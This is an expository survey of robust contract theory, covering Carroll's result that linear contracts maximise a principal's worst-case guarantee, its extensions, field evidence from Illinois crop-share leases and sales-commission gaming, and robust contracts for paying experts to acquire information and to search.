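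Many other contracts tie with it. Any contract that pays 60 for an output of 180, and never more than a third of output, also guarantees the principal 40. The known action never produces an output strictly between 0 and 180, so the principal can cut pay for those outputs without making the action less attractive to the agent.

Carroll rules out such ties with a full-support condition. Every known action, except doing nothing, must have some chance of producing an output at or near every possible level. Under this condition, every optimal contract is linear. If a contract w differs from its support line w′, then w′ pays strictly more at some outputs, and the agent's known action sometimes produces them. That action is therefore worth strictly more to him under w′. Since λ is positive, the principal's guarantee is also strictly higher, so w is not optimal.

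A small change to the known action breaks the tie. Suppose the action yields 180 with probability 0.49 and 0 with probability 0.49, with the remaining 0.02 spread evenly over the outputs in between. Expected output is still 90, so the 1/3 share still guarantees the principal 40. A bonus of 60 for an output of 180 now pays the agent 29.4 on average, which makes the known action worth 19.4 to him. The principal's guarantee under the bonus falls to 38.8, and no other bonus for that output would bring it back to 40.

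## What the theorem assumes and how far it extends

Carroll relaxed several of the theorem's unrealistic-looking assumptions one at a time and found that a linear contract, or a close variant of one, was still the best. These assumptions are that the agent might be able to produce valuable output without effort, that the principal treats every conceivable action as possible, and that she offers one contract without asking him anything. The result depends more on limited liability and risk neutrality.

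### When output cannot be free

Under a share of 1/3, the principal's worst case in the running example is an action that costs the agent nothing and has an expected output of 60. Few employers would think that possible. Suppose she knows that an expected output of m costs the agent at least b(m), where b is convex, so each additional unit of expected output adds at least as much to the minimum cost as the one before. Carroll proved that a linear contract still gives the best guarantee.

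A lower bound on the agent's costs changes the best share. Suppose each unit of expected output costs him at least 1/10, so that producing 90 costs at least 9, slightly less than the known action's cost of 10. Under a share of 1/5, the known action pays him 18 and leaves him 8 after its cost. Any other action leaves him at most 1/10 per unit, so it must produce at least 80 on average to match that. The principal keeps four fifths of the output, which guarantees her 64 instead of 40. She can pay a smaller share because the agent no longer saves much by switching to another action.

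The proof requires b to be convex because it again uses a straight line to separate two regions. One is the convex hull of the contract's curve. The other contains every combination of expected output and expected pay at which the agent might switch and the principal would get less than her guarantee. When b is convex, this second region is convex too, so the line exists.

The same argument works when the principal observes variables besides output and knows how they relate to cost. A sales manager might also see how many clients a salesperson visited, and know that visits take effort. The best contract is then an affine function of output and these variables.

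In one of Carroll's examples, the best contract is quadratic in output. The principal observes only output y, but she knows that any action costs the agent at least h(E[y]) − κ·Var[y], where h is convex and κ is a positive constant. Erratic output can therefore cost less to produce than steady output with the same average. Since the variance depends only on the averages of y and y², she can treat y² as a second observed variable. The best contract is then affine in y and y², and the y² term lets her adjust pay for the variance that lowers the agent's cost.

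With a cost bound, the proof no longer rules out nonlinear contracts that do as well as the best affine one, even under the full-support condition. The model can also include actions that the agent enjoys, but no contract guarantees the principal anything if the agent's private benefits could be very large.

### Which unknown actions the principal must consider

The worst case requires only one unknown action, so the theorem still holds if the principal believes the agent has at most one action she doesn't know about.

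The principal doesn't have to be sure that the agent has any particular action either. Suppose she knows that he has one of two actions, but not which one. The first has expected output 90 and cost 10, and the second has expected output 160 and cost 40. She can then be sure only that he earns at least what the less valuable action would give him. Her best contract gives him 3/7 of the output, which makes both actions worth about 28.6 to him and guarantees her about 38. If she knew which action he had, she could guarantee herself 40 in either case. Carroll showed that a linear contract remains optimal in such cases, provided that Nature can add any single action to those the agent certainly has.

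The result fails if every unknown action must resemble a known one. The bonus of 60 for an output of at least 100 had a low guarantee because the agent might have an action that produces exactly 100, which the known action never does. If the principal can rule out such actions, she has much less reason to avoid the bonus.

*Locally robust contracts for moral hazard* (Carroll and Meng, 2016) recommends a smaller change when the principal is only slightly unsure how actions translate into output. She keeps the contract she would have offered without this uncertainty and refunds a small fraction of her profit to the agent. As the uncertainty shrinks, no other adjustment that ignores the details of the environment does appreciably better in the worst case.

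The refund helps because it gives the agent a small stake in the principal's profit, which can lead him to choose the action that is better for her when he is nearly indifferent. The six-output schedule described earlier failed if the three costly actions each cost the agent 0.05 more than the principal believed, because he then took the free one. A refund of 6% would add about 0.18 to his payoff from the action she wants and less than 0.12 to his payoff from the free one. The difference exceeds the extra cost of 0.05, so he would take the action she wants and leave her with about 2.77 instead of just under 2.

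### An agent with other offers

Limited liability does not ensure that the job is worth taking. Suppose the agent could earn 30 elsewhere, after his costs. A share of 1/3 makes the known action worth only 20 to him. The principal could add a fixed payment of 10, but that would reduce her guarantee from 40 to 30. If she instead raises the share to 4/9, the known action is also worth 30 to him, but her guarantee falls only to 37.5.

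The larger share is better for the principal because the agent will then give up only 22.5 units of output, instead of 30, to avoid the cost of 10. Whenever the principal pays a fixed amount to attract the agent, she can improve her guarantee by replacing some of it with a larger share. The best contract is therefore still linear.

### Asking the agent what he can do

A principal who knew the agent's technology before choosing a contract could always do better than the theorem's guarantee, as long as the best share is positive. In the running example, if the agent would choose an action that costs at least 5 under a share of 1/3, that action must produce at least 75 on average to be worth 20 to him, so the principal gets at least 50. If he would choose an action that costs less, she can design a linear contract around it instead. For example, if the action is free, she can pay nothing and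 keep an expected output of at least 60. Carroll's general argument implies that she can always get at least 41.3 here, compared with 40 when she must choose without knowing the technology.

Carroll proved that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, which might reveal this information, gives the principal no better guarantee than a single contract. For example, an agent with a free action that produces slightly more than 60 would not pick a contract that pays nothing if the menu also offered a share of 1/3.

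His proof uses revealed preference, which draws conclusions from what the agent chooses when he could have chosen something else. Let w₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick from the menu. If w₀ alone had a lower guarantee than the menu, there would be some unknown action that the agent prefers under w₀ and that leaves the principal with less than the menu's guarantee.

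Suppose the principal offers the menu to an agent who has the known actions and this unknown one. He could pick w₀ and take the unknown action, which would earn him more than any known action does under any contract on the menu. He therefore takes the unknown action whichever contract he picks, and earns at least as much from it as he would under w₀. The surplus from that action is fixed, so the principal gets no more than she would under w₀. This contradicts the menu's guarantee, which is higher.

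The proof applies to menus of ordinary contracts, but Kambhampati (2022) proved that choosing at random among linear contracts raises the guarantee whenever the best share is positive.

### Limited liability, and projects that need both parties

The theorem holds for any fixed minimum payment, not only zero, and the best contract pays that minimum plus a share of output. Without a minimum, the principal would sell the project to the agent.

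Selling the project is no longer a solution if the principal also has work to do. For example, a franchisor advertises the brand while the franchisee runs the local outlet, and she would have no reason to advertise if she had sold all rights to the revenue. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) studies this problem without limited liability. In the basic model, the principal first decides whether to supply a costly input, without which there is no output. If she supplies it, the agent chooses an action, possibly one unknown to the principal. The contract must assure the agent that he will not lose on average. The principal gets her best guarantee from a contract under which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps a constant share of output.

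Suppose the known action has expected output 90 and cost 10, as before, and the input costs the principal 25. The best contract gives the agent 2/3 of the output for a fee of 50. He breaks even on the known action, which is worth 50 to him before the fee. Any action he prefers must produce at least 75 on average, and the principal's third of that covers the input, so she is guaranteed the fee of 50. A larger share would make the agent less willing to sacrifice output, but the principal's smaller share might not cover the input, and she could then do better by taking the fee and supplying nothing.

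If the input costs more than 40, no contract works, because the principal's part of the output must cover her cost even in the worst case, and no share guarantees her more than 40 from output. This rules out an input costing 45, even though it would leave a surplus of 35. When the input costs exactly 40, the best contract guarantees her 20, so a tiny increase in its cost can eliminate that guarantee.

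Linear contracts can lose their advantage when the principal has several inputs to choose from. In an example from Carroll and Bolte, an expensive input costs her 4 and lets the agent produce 24 at a cost of 8. A cheap one costs her 2 and lets him produce 12 at a cost of 3. If he paid her a fee of 8 for a 2/3 share of the output, she would be guaranteed 8 by supplying the expensive input. But once he has signed, she can guarantee herself 8.5 by supplying the cheap one, and he could lose 3. A nonlinear contract solves this by paying him nothing for the first 12 units and more for the next 12. With the cheap input, he would then have too little reason to work, so the principal supplies the expensive one.

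This solution relies on predicting exactly how the principal will behave. If the cheap input also let the agent produce 24 at a cost of 9, and the principal knew this when she chose, she would supply that input under the nonlinear contract and the agent could lose 1. Carroll and Bolte analyse three ways of adding uncertainty about her knowledge or her available inputs, and a linear contract is again optimal in each. In the version where she knows the agent's whole technology, they have to exclude contracts under which pay sometimes falls as output rises.

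### Ties, risk and beliefs

Carroll assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. To justify this, Carroll suggests treating a contract as a payment rule plus a recommended action, which the agent follows unless he has a reason not to.

Risk neutrality affects the shape of the contract. A 2012 draft by Carroll gives the principal and the agent known utility functions, u_P and u_A, which describe how much they value different amounts of money. The best contract then satisfies

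u_A(w(y)) = α·u_P(y − w(y)) + β,

so the agent's utility from pay is an affine function of the principal's utility from profit. If only the agent is risk-averse, his pay curves upward as output rises, because each further unit of utility costs the principal more money. For example, if his utility is the square root of his pay, α is 1/10 and β is zero, he receives 1 when output is 11, 9 when it is 39 and 36 when it is 96. The constant β may not be zero in the best contract, since removing it could change which action a risk-averse agent prefers.

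*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) drops the assumption that the principal and agent agree on the probability of each output, but assumes the agent chooses only an effort level, at a known cost. If both agree on the average output from each effort level, the best contract is linear, possibly with a floor of zero on the payment: w(y) = max(αy + β, 0).

In one example, low, medium and high effort produce 40, 80 and 120 on average and cost the agent 0, 5 and 20. Output cannot exceed 160. The principal believes that each effort level produces its average for certain, but she doesn't know what the agent believes about the spread of output. Paying him 3/8 of output gets him to choose high effort whatever he believes and leaves her 75. She does better by paying him all output above 80 and nothing below it. He might then choose medium or high effort, depending on his beliefs,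 but she expects to keep 80 either way.

The floor becomes risky if output can be as high as 250. An agent might then prefer low effort if he believes it has a small chance of producing 250, and the principal would expect only 40. The 3/8 share is then the best contract. Rosenthal proves more generally that linear contracts are optimal when the range of possible outputs is wide enough compared with the range of averages. Dumav and Khan, in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, also find linear contracts optimal when the agent himself is unsure of the odds and each party judges a contract by its own worst case.

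### When the technology is known

Carroll's warning against assuming linear contracts when the technology is known also applies to these extensions. Even with the cost bound of 1/10 per unit, which is close to the known action's cost of 1/9 per unit, a share of 1/9 guarantees the principal nothing. An action with expected output 1 and cost 1/10 would earn the agent 1/90, more than he gets from the known action, and he could also prefer actions that produce even less.

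## How the theory compares with pay schemes in practice

Carroll offered the 2015 theorem partly to explain why linear contracts are common. Field evidence shows that fixed shares are standard in farm leases and several other trades, but not in the pay of salespeople at large firms. It also shows that bonuses and rising commissions often lead salespeople to act in ways their employers don't want. There is very little evidence that anyone sets a share by thinking about the worst case.

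### Where fixed shares are common

Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, observe that contracts for sharing revenue or profit, such as franchise agreements, tend to follow simple and often linear rules. The parties rarely tailor the terms to a particular partner or market, and they change them less over time than theories of optimal contracts suggest. Carroll and Meng cite this paper and one other when they call linear contracts common. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, notes that American house sellers usually pay their estate agent 6% of the price, and that many people suing for damages pay their lawyer a fixed percentage of the award.

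The best data come from farming. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) uses a 1995 survey of tenant farmers in Illinois. Of 1,704 leases, 55% gave each side a fixed share of the crop and 41% charged a fixed rent per acre. Fewer than 4% took any other form.

There are other explanations for these contracts besides Carroll's model, and one of them may fit Illinois better. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps the whole crop, so the landlord has in effect sold him the project. Limited liability rules out such a sale in the model, but two fifths of the Illinois leases have a fixed rent, and many of the tenants own a lot of expensive equipment. Tenants who share the crop may prefer to do so because the landlord then bears part of the risk of a bad harvest.

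Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine offer another explanation for linear contracts. When both parties have work to do, as in a franchise, each needs a stake in the revenue. In their model a linear contract can be optimal, and adjusting its terms to each case may bring little or no gain. This explanation doesn't require the principal to worry about unknown actions.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, describes the pay of both salespeople and executives as typically nonlinear. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), in *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, cite a 1998 survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95% used sales plans with a quota, a level of sales that people must reach before they earn any incentive pay. According to Steenburgh (2008), 35% of firms in that survey combined bonuses with commissions. This evidence contrasts with the view of Dütting and colleagues,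 who describe linear contracts as the most common form in practice, and with *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), which calls them "remarkably prevalent".

### Customary fractions

If landlords set shares by Carroll's formula, √(c/E[y]), the tenant's share would depend on the ratio of his cost to the expected crop. If land yielded twice as much for the same work, his share would fall by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 1/2 to roughly 0.35. If the work doubled too, his share would stay the same.

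In Illinois, crop shares within a region barely vary with soil quality. Young and Burke found that the best farms in a county often had expected yields nearly twice those of the worst. Yet 94.8% of the 781 crop-share leases in the north of the state split the corn equally. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, 53.5% of 142 leases gave the tenant 2/3 of the corn, 31% gave him 3/5 and 14% gave him 1/2. Southern tenants typically got a larger share than northern ones even on equally good soil, although wages in the south were lower.

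The sharecropping model of Hurwicz and Shapiro gives an even split regardless of how productive the tenant is, so it fits the north better. But it can explain the larger shares in the south only if the form of the tenant's costs changes at the regional boundary.

Tenants on good land may work harder, which would justify keeping the same share. Burke tested this with records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. The farms had soil ratings from 45 to 100. For every 10 points, a tenant's net income rose by $5.60 an acre, about 15% of the median tenant's income per acre.

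To earn this extra income, tenants with an even split would have had to make yields rise with soil quality at least twice as fast as they do when everyone farms the same way. On test plots with fixed inputs, each point of soil quality added 1.04 bushels of corn an acre, but on the actual farms it added only 0.94. Burke also found no sign that tenants' incomes were riskier on better soil, so the extra money was probably not compensation for risk.

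Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argued in 2009 that optimal shares could cluster on simple fractions if competition matched the best tenants with the best land. The yields in Burke's data are evidence against that explanation too, because matching better tenants with better land should have widened the gap in output.

Young and Burke conclude that custom plays a large part in setting crop shares. A landlord and tenant can agree quickly on a simple fraction that their neighbours already use, and so avoid a long argument with someone they will have to work with. Data from West Bengal in 1975–76 show the same habit, with about two thirds of crop-share contracts using a share of one half. Burke notes that a landlord who gives up some income to follow custom may still be acting sensibly, since custom saves the cost of bargaining.

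The landlord may also lose little of her guarantee by following custom. Suppose better land doubles the expected output in the running example to 180, while the cost stays at 10. The best share falls from 1/3 to about 0.24, which guarantees her 105. If she keeps the share at 1/3, she is guaranteed 100.

Carroll suggests a looser version of the theory, in which people can't solve their contracting problems exactly and settle for a contract that is sure to do reasonably well in a range of simplified models. This could explain why people share output, but not which fraction they choose. Because a wide range of shares would do reasonably well, this version is hard to test, and uniform shares are only weak evidence against it.

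### Gaming quotas and rising commissions

Oyer looked for gaming in the timing of US companies' sales from 1985 to 1992. Among manufacturers, sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, even after allowing for the ordinary calendar cycle. Salespeople rushing to meet annual targets would produce this pattern, but it doesn't show whether they were moving sales from one year to the next or just working harder as the deadline approached.

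Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, used records of individual deals at a leading business software company. Such firms often pay an accelerating commission, a percentage that rises with the salesperson's total sales for the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a blog post about this research, gives a typical schedule in which the rate is 2% for sales of $100,000, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million and 25% for $8 million.

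If the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, two $500,000 deals earn the salesperson $50,000 when they close in different quarters and $80,000 when they close in the same one. She can gain $30,000 by delaying the first deal, or by offering the second customer a discount to sign early. A fixed commission rate would not give her this incentive to shift the timing of deals.

*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak 2014) describes the data Larkin used, which cover nearly 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000 each, by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople gave significantly larger discounts in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue, and rules out that the company was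 deliberately charging different customers different prices.

That figure is not what the company would have gained by switching to a fixed commission. Rising rates may also have made people work harder, and Larkin suggests that they attract salespeople who overestimate their chances of reaching the top rates. Kwak, who worked in the industry, suspects that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay.

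The company may also have known what its salespeople could do. Kwak thinks any economist would see at once that the plan rewards moving deals between quarters. Larkin's evidence supports Carroll's view that agents can do much more than choose a level of effort, but it doesn't show that the designer couldn't foresee their actions.

Not all salespeople game their pay schemes. Steenburgh found no evidence that salespeople at an office-equipment company were shifting orders between periods. Kishore and colleagues suggest that the orders were too large and involved too many people to move easily. But the software deals in which Larkin found gaming were also large, so size alone can't explain the difference.

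Managers can also game the quotas of the people they supervise. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson 2013) uses pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

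*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, by Pierce and co-authors, reports a randomised trial at 294 car dealerships. Paying bonuses in advance and taking them back from people who missed their targets, rather than paying them afterwards, reduced sales by 5%, or $45 million over four months. Some behavioural economists had proposed advance bonuses on the theory that people work harder to avoid a loss, but Pierce and his co-authors link the fall in sales to stronger incentives for gaming. Both groups of dealerships had the same targets and bonuses, so the trial doesn't compare either scheme with linear pay.

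### A switch from bonuses to commissions

Kishore and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They persuaded a drug company in an emerging economy to change how it paid the sales staff in 458 territories. Under the old plan, staff received a lump sum if they met a quarterly quota. From October 2008, they received a commission of 8.33% on all sales above a lower quota, set at 70% of what the quota would have been under the old plan. Someone who exactly met the old quota would earn the same under either plan.

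Sales per person, adjusted for season, territory and other factors, rose by about 24%. The least productive territories improved most. Salespeople also shifted sales between quarters much less often. Under the bonus plan, groups that had already met their quota sold about a third less than usual in the last month of the quarter and about a third more in the following month. Under the commission plan, groups that had passed their quota sold more in the last month, with no drop afterwards.

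The shape of the pay schedule may not account for the whole improvement, because the new plan also paid at least as much as the old one at every level of sales, and more at most levels above the lower quota. The share of staff who met their quota rose from 14% to 60%, and average incentive pay more than doubled, although it remained small compared with sales. Every territory switched at the same time, so there was no control group.

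The new plan was not fully linear, because it paid no commission below the quota. Carroll measures output from its lowest possible level, so a commission on sales above a quota would count as linear if sales could never fall below that quota. But about 40% of staff missed even the lower quota. The plan looks more like the contract Carroll and Meng recommended for an agent who sees a random shock before choosing effort.

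The commission also drew staff away from doctors. Staff were supposed to visit both doctors, to build long-term demand, and pharmacies, to get immediate orders. Average daily visits to doctors fell from 10.1 to 7.9, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. Under the old plan, staff who had met their quota had nothing more to gain from pharmacies that quarter, so they spent more time with doctors.

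Strong incentives for one task don't always harm performance on another. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a paper on a field experiment in Chinese factories, lists several earlier experiments in which paying workers for quantity had no effect on quality.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Cadsby, Song and Tapon compared three kinds of pay in a laboratory experiment in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* Participants made words from sets of letters and reported their own results, so they could cheat. Some earned a fixed amount per word, some earned a bonus for reaching a target and others competed for a prize. Productivity was similar under all three schemes, but participants with a target claimed significantly more words that they hadn't found.

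Fixed shares can encourage false reports too. De Janvry and Sadoulet (2007), in *Optimal share contracts with moral hazard on effort and in output reporting*, model a tenant who can hide part of the harvest. With an even split, he gets half of each bushel he reports and all of each bushel he hides. Carroll's theorem doesn't cover this case, because in his model the principal always sees the true output.

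In the word game, the experimenters chose the pay schemes and knew that participants could cheat. Very few experiments have the pay set by someone who knows only some of the agent's options, and there seems to be no published laboratory test of Carroll's model. A test could give participants the role of the principal and tell them about one action. Half would be told that the agent has no other way to produce output, and the rest that he might have others. Worst-case reasoning predicts that the second group would offer a larger share, close to √(c/E[y]). The experimenter would need to choose numbers that keep this share away from familiar fractions such as a half or a third, which people might offer out of habit.

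## Paying experts to gather information and do research, 2013 to 2026

When a client hires a market researcher or a scientific adviser, the report she buys has no value until she acts on it. Its value then depends on the decisions open to her and on how the world turns out. She may also have little idea what the expert could investigate, which is often why she needs one.

Most earlier work on paying for information focused on getting people to report truthfully what they already know, rather than to find out more. Carroll noted in 2013 that scoring rules and prediction markets mainly serve this purpose. Theorists who assumed that the principal knows every investigation the expert could carry out were able to find the best contract only in special cases.

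### An expert with unknown methods

In *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, Carroll (2019) applies the worst-case approach to this problem, using a model he first circulated in 2013. The principal must pick one decision from a set D. Her payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world, which neither she nor the expert knows yet. They agree on the prior, which gives the probability of each state.

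The expert's actions are now experiments, which include any way of learning about the state. An experiment consists of a cost to the expert and a probability distribution over the beliefs he might hold afterwards, called posteriors. The posteriors must average to the prior, the belief he held beforehand. For example, if a study has an even chance of raising the probability of a strong market from 50% to 90%, it must otherwise lower that probability to 10% on average.

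The principal knows some of the experiments the expert can run and thinks he may be able to run others. The expert makes a report, the principal makes a decision, and the state later becomes public. The expert's pay can depend on the report and the state but can never be negative.

The natural linear contract pays the expert a fixed share of what his recommended decision earns. Suppose a phone maker must choose between a large phone and a small one. Buyers are equally likely to want either size. The right size earns 400 and the wrong one earns nothing, so she expects 200 without advice. She knows the expert can run a study that costs him 10 and identifies the right size 90% of the time. Following its result would raise her expected earnings to 360.

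With a share of 1/6, the expert expects to gain 60 − 10 = 50 from this study, so his expected pay is at least 50 whichever study he chooses. The principal keeps five times what she pays him, so her guarantee is 5 × 50 = 250, as in Carroll's output model. The worst case is a free study that is right slightly more than 75% of the time. The best share is again the square root of the known study's cost divided by its expected earnings, √(10/360) = 1/6.

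However, the principal in the output model gets nothing without the agent, whereas the phone maker could expect to earn 200 on her own. The expert takes a share of that 200 too. If the study cost him more than about 23, no share would guarantee her more than 200, even though the study adds 160 to her expected earnings.

### Basing pay on a smaller set of decisions

The principal can sometimes avoid sharing money that she would have earned anyway. In Carroll's example, every decision earns at least 100 in a certain state, so when that state occurs, she can pay the expert a third of what she earns above 100. Deducting the 100 doesn't weaken his incentive to learn, because he can't influence the state. The phone maker has nothing to deduct, because the wrong phone earns zero in either state.

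Some decisions force her to add to his pay instead. Suppose the phone maker could also build a special factory for large phones.

| Decision | Payoff if buyers want large phones | Payoff if buyers want small phones |
|---|---|---|
| Large phone | 400 | 0 |
| Small phone | 0 | 400 |
| Large phone with a special factory | 420 | −300 |

The factory is the best choice only if the principal is more than about 94% sure that buyers want large phones. If the expert received a sixth of the payoff from any decision he recommended, he would owe 50 when a factory failed. Limited liability rules this out, so she would have to add 50 to his pay whenever buyers want small phones, whatever he had recommended. This would cost her 25 on average and reduce her guarantee from 250 to 225. Changing his share would recover only about 2.

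She could give up the factory, but then she would lose the extra 20 if the expert turned out to have a way of being certain. Carroll's solution, the restricted-investment contract, lets her keep the option without basing the expert's pay on it. The expert names the best decision d from the full set D and the best decision d′ from a smaller set D′. The principal carries out d, but she pays him according to what d′ would have earned:

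payment = α × (payoff from d′ in the realised state) + β(state).

For the phone maker, D′ contains only the two ordinary phones, and β is zero. An expert who is certain that buyers want large phones recommends the factory as d and the large phone as d′. The phone maker earns 420, and the expert gets a sixth of 400. Her guarantee is back to 250, since on average d is never worth less to her than d′.

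The smaller set lowers the average payment by allowing a lower β. Pay never goes negative only if β in each state is at least −α times the lowest payoff that any decision in D′ earns there. Removing a decision that does very badly in some state raises this lowest payoff, so β can fall. But the expert then has no reason to look for information that matters only to the removed decision. The phone maker loses nothing by removing the factory, because the study she knows about never makes anyone 94% sure. If she also removed the small phone, the expert would have no reason to find out anything.

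Carroll proves that, under quite general conditions, some restricted-investment contract has the best guarantee. The plain linear contract is the special case where D′ is the full set, and Carroll notes in his survey that it is sometimes optimal.

The contract may be hard to use in practice. Because the expert's pay doesn't depend on d, he has no reason to mislead the principal about it, but also no financial reason to take care over it. The two parties must also agree on what d′ would have earned, even if nobody tried it, and the state must become public, which may take years or never happen. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies how far noise in the information that contracts can use limits the incentives a principal can give an expert.

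### Known costs and unknown priors

The principal knows more in conventional models. In a model by Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), the expert's evidence is unverifiable, but the principal knows what each kind of learning costs him. She can then induce him to acquire any information he can get. In some cases she pays no more than she would if she could watch him work.

Yoder's 2022 model has two states and a researcher who knows his own costs. The principal doesn't know these costs but assigns probabilities to them, and she can base pay on the results of his experiment. *Contracting for Information* (2026) adds a hidden investment that makes the researcher more likely to have low costs. The principal offers a menu of experiments, each with its own payment, and the researcher's choice reveals whether his costs are high or low. Normally she would distort the experiment meant for the high-cost researcher.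 When she also wants to encourage the investment, the best menu sometimes removes this distortion.

A menu of contracts helps a principal who assigns probabilities to the types of researcher, because she can accept a worse result with one type in return for a better one with another. Carroll's principal has no such probabilities, so she can't weigh that trade. Carroll proved that a menu of ordinary contracts doesn't improve her guarantee in the output model.

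All of these models, including Carroll's, take the prior over states as given. In *Robust Information Acquisition Design* (2023, revised January 2026), Gao and Luo look for rules that work for any prior. Their designer pays no money. She commits to how she will act on each possible experiment and result, and the other party then chooses an experiment. A rule is robust if, in each state, it leads to the same action whatever the prior.

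A drug regulator, for example, could promise to approve a drug that works and reject any application whose trial leaves doubt. A company that always wants approval can then do no better than run a trial that fully reveals whether the drug works, however likely it thinks success is. Gao and Luo prove that a designer can achieve every rule in this way if and only if one action is the worst for the other party in every state. The regulator's threat works because rejection is always worst for the company.

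If the other party's least favourite action varies with the state, some rules are no longer robust. With two possible actions, a and b, a robust rule must choose a at least as often in every state where that party prefers a as in any state where it prefers b.

Gao and Luo assume that the other party can run any experiment and ask whether the outcome stays the same, not how much the designer is guaranteed to earn. So this kind of robustness does not protect the designer from unknown actions.

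### Research as a search through projects

A researcher often tries one idea, sees how it turns out and then decides whether to try another. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) adds this kind of search to Carroll's output model. Each project has a cost and a probability distribution over prizes, and the agent learns the prize only after paying the cost. He can try any number of projects, in any order, and then hands over one of the prizes he has found. The principal sees only that prize. She knows of one project and thinks he may have others.

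Suppose the known project costs 10 and yields 180 or nothing with equal chance, so its surplus is 80. An agent who keeps all the output and already has a prize of x can expect to gain ½ × (180 − x) from trying this project, before paying the cost. He breaks even when ½ × (180 − x) = 10, or x = 160. This break-even prize is the project's index, which Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979. The best strategy is to try projects from the highest index to the lowest and stop once the best prize found so far is larger than every remaining index.

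Linear contracts do better in this setting than in the one-shot model. With a share of 1/3, the principal no longer has to worry about a free project that yields a certain prize of 60. The agent would earn 20 from that prize, but he could still try the known project, which gives him an even chance of earning 60 instead. The expected gain of 20 exceeds the project's cost of 10, so he tries it.

The principal's risk under a linear contract is that the agent has a free, safe prize just large enough to make him stop. If his share is 2/9, a sure prize of slightly more than 90 would be enough, and would leave the principal with about 70. She would also get 70 if he had no other project, and no other share guarantees her more.

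A debt contract does better. The principal takes the first 160 of any prize, and the agent keeps the rest. The known project pays him 20 half the time, which just covers his cost, so she gets the full surplus of 80 if he has no other project. A safe prize can stop him from trying the known project only if it pays him something, so it must exceed 160, and then she gets 160. Her guarantee is therefore 80, the most any contract could secure.

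In the one-shot model, the same debt contract guarantees the principal nothing, because the agent would switch to a free long shot (here at 180), however small its chance, as he would with the 1/9 share. When he can search, he tries the long shot first and, if it fails, moves on to the known project. Adding projects can't remove that second attempt. The agent is indifferent about making the second attempt, and the model assumes that he does what the principal prefers. Durandard and colleagues show that a contract very close to debt gives him a strict reason to continue and costs the principal almost nothing.

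Other contracts do as well as pure debt. Let s₀ be the surplus of the known project. A contract is optimal if and only if it leaves the principal at least the first s₀ of any prize and its expected payment for the known project equals the agent's cost. In the example, the principal could take the first 80 and give the agent a fifth of the rest. She could also give him everything above 80, up to a maximum of 20. Both contracts pay him 20 for a prize of 180.

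Small changes to the model break these ties. Pure debt is the only optimal contract if the agent can repeat a project as often as he likes, as when drilling for oil. In the example, he would keep trying until he found 180, and the principal would get 160. Sharing the output above the debt is appropriate if the principal also has work to do, and capping the agent's pay is appropriate if the agent is risk-averse.

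The principal can't generally secure the full surplus if she knows of several projects, though the best contract still includes some debt. The model assumes that a failed project costs her nothing, since the agent pays for the search and the worst prize is zero. Durandard and colleagues acknowledge that the risk-taking they want to encourage may be harmful in other settings.

### Learning from earlier specialists

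In the search model, the principal learns nothing until the end. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022), the principal hires a series of specialists for one period each and sees which action each one takes before making the next offer. She learns the action's cost and its distribution over output, but she can base pay only on output. The original model had two periods, and a version from November 2026 allows any finite number.

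What the principal learns from one specialist about the next depends on how their technologies are related. If the technologies are unrelated, she learns nothing useful and should offer Carroll's contract every time.

The technology may instead grow over time without losing any actions, so the principal can add each action she observes to the known technology. Suppose she hires two specialists, gives equal weight to both periods and initially knows the action that costs 10 and has expected output 90. She offers the first specialist a share of 1/3, and he takes a free action with expected output slightly above 60. She gets about 40, as in Carroll's worst case, but she has discovered a free action, so she can pay the next specialist nothing and still expect about 60.

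Nature therefore does better to offer the first specialist an action with a small cost. In the worst case, this action costs about 2.2 and has an expected output of about 67. The principal gets about 44.5 in each period, for a total of 89, compared with 80 if she couldn't learn. Liu shows that the principal should raise the first share to make it harder for Nature to hide valuable actions. In this example, the best first share is about 0.37, but raising the share adds less than 1 to the total, so almost all the benefit comes from watching what the specialist does.

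In the third case, all the specialists have the same technology. The principal can then also rule out any action that an earlier specialist would have preferred to the one he took. If the first specialist takes the known action under a share of 1/3, the principal can offer the same share again and be sure of at least 60. Since repeating a contract is worth more when she keeps more of the output, the first share should be lower than in the one-period problem.

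Liu proves that starting with a linear contract is optimal for the principal in all three cases. When the technology is constant, her best later contracts depend on her first one. If she has already offered a nonlinear contract, her best next step may be to repeat it, or to repeat it and add a share of the output it left her. If she starts with a linear contract, she has no reason to switch to a nonlinear one later.

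### Bonuses for launching a product

A principal can also pay for a successful test instead of waiting to see what a discovery is worth. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an engineer who proposes a new feature for a website and decides whether to test it. Testing uses both his resources and the company's. The company launches the feature if its measured effect exceeds a fixed threshold, but the measurement is noisy, so useless or harmful features sometimes pass.

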